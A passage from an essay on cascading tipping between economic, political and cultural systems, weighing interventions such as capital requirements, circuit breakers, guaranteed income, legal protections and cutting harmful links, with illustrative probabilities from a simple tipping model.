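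Financial regulators use versions of these measures. Capital requirements widen margins. The bank in the earlier example, which lost 5 when one borrower failed, would have survived with capital of 6 instead of 4. Ring-fencing weakens links by separating ordinary deposits from riskier business. Circuit breakers halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, which gives people time but doesn't restore anyone's capital.

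A social circuit breaker might be a rule that emergency powers expire after 60 days, or that a constitutional change needs the approval of two successive parliaments. Either could keep institutions intact through a temporary shock. If workers have permanently lost leverage, a delay helps only if someone uses it to restore that leverage or reduce the pressure on politics.

### What the interventions cost

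An income that doesn't depend on work would reduce the hardship through which economic change affects politics. Common Wealth's *Breaking the Cycle* argues that an authoritarian coalition is exploiting economic instability in the United States. It proposes a broader response that would make people less dependent on markets for essentials and increase the state's capacity. In the tipping model, these changes would weaken the economy's effect on politics.

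Payments worth 10% of national income would take nearly half the revenue of the low-wage state in the earlier tax example. A legal right to the payments would make people less dependent on the government's goodwill.

Stronger legal protection of political rights would widen the political margin, for example by making it harder to postpone elections or dismiss judges. But lawmakers can entrench other kinds of rules too. In 2022, Tennessee put its right-to-work law, which weakens unions, into the state constitution. Courts are also part of the political system they are meant to protect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* goes further, arguing that attempts to use one domain to correct another will fail because the correcting domain is declining too. The paper doesn't demonstrate this, but the possibility is a good reason to pass protections before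 they are needed.

Cutting links carries a different risk, because some links are stabilising. In the protective version of the tipping equation, ending the state's dependence on workers could itself tip politics. Climate models also suggest that stabilising links matter. In *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, West Antarctica was involved in 87% of cascades, while Greenland, which receives stabilising links, was involved in far fewer. Their different thresholds may explain some of that gap.

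The chain can include a stabilising link from culture to politics. Suppose a culture that still values elections adds 0.1 to the political margin. Politics then tips with probability 0.20, and all three systems tip with probability 0.06. If a reform cut all influence between culture and politics, a full cascade would become impossible, but the chance of politics tipping would rise from 0.20 to 0.30.

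Cutting only the influence of politics on culture would keep that chance at 0.20 and still prevent the full cascade, but it requires knowing which direction of influence is harmful. A law could, for instance, stop ministers from choosing what broadcasters say while leaving journalists free to criticise ministers.
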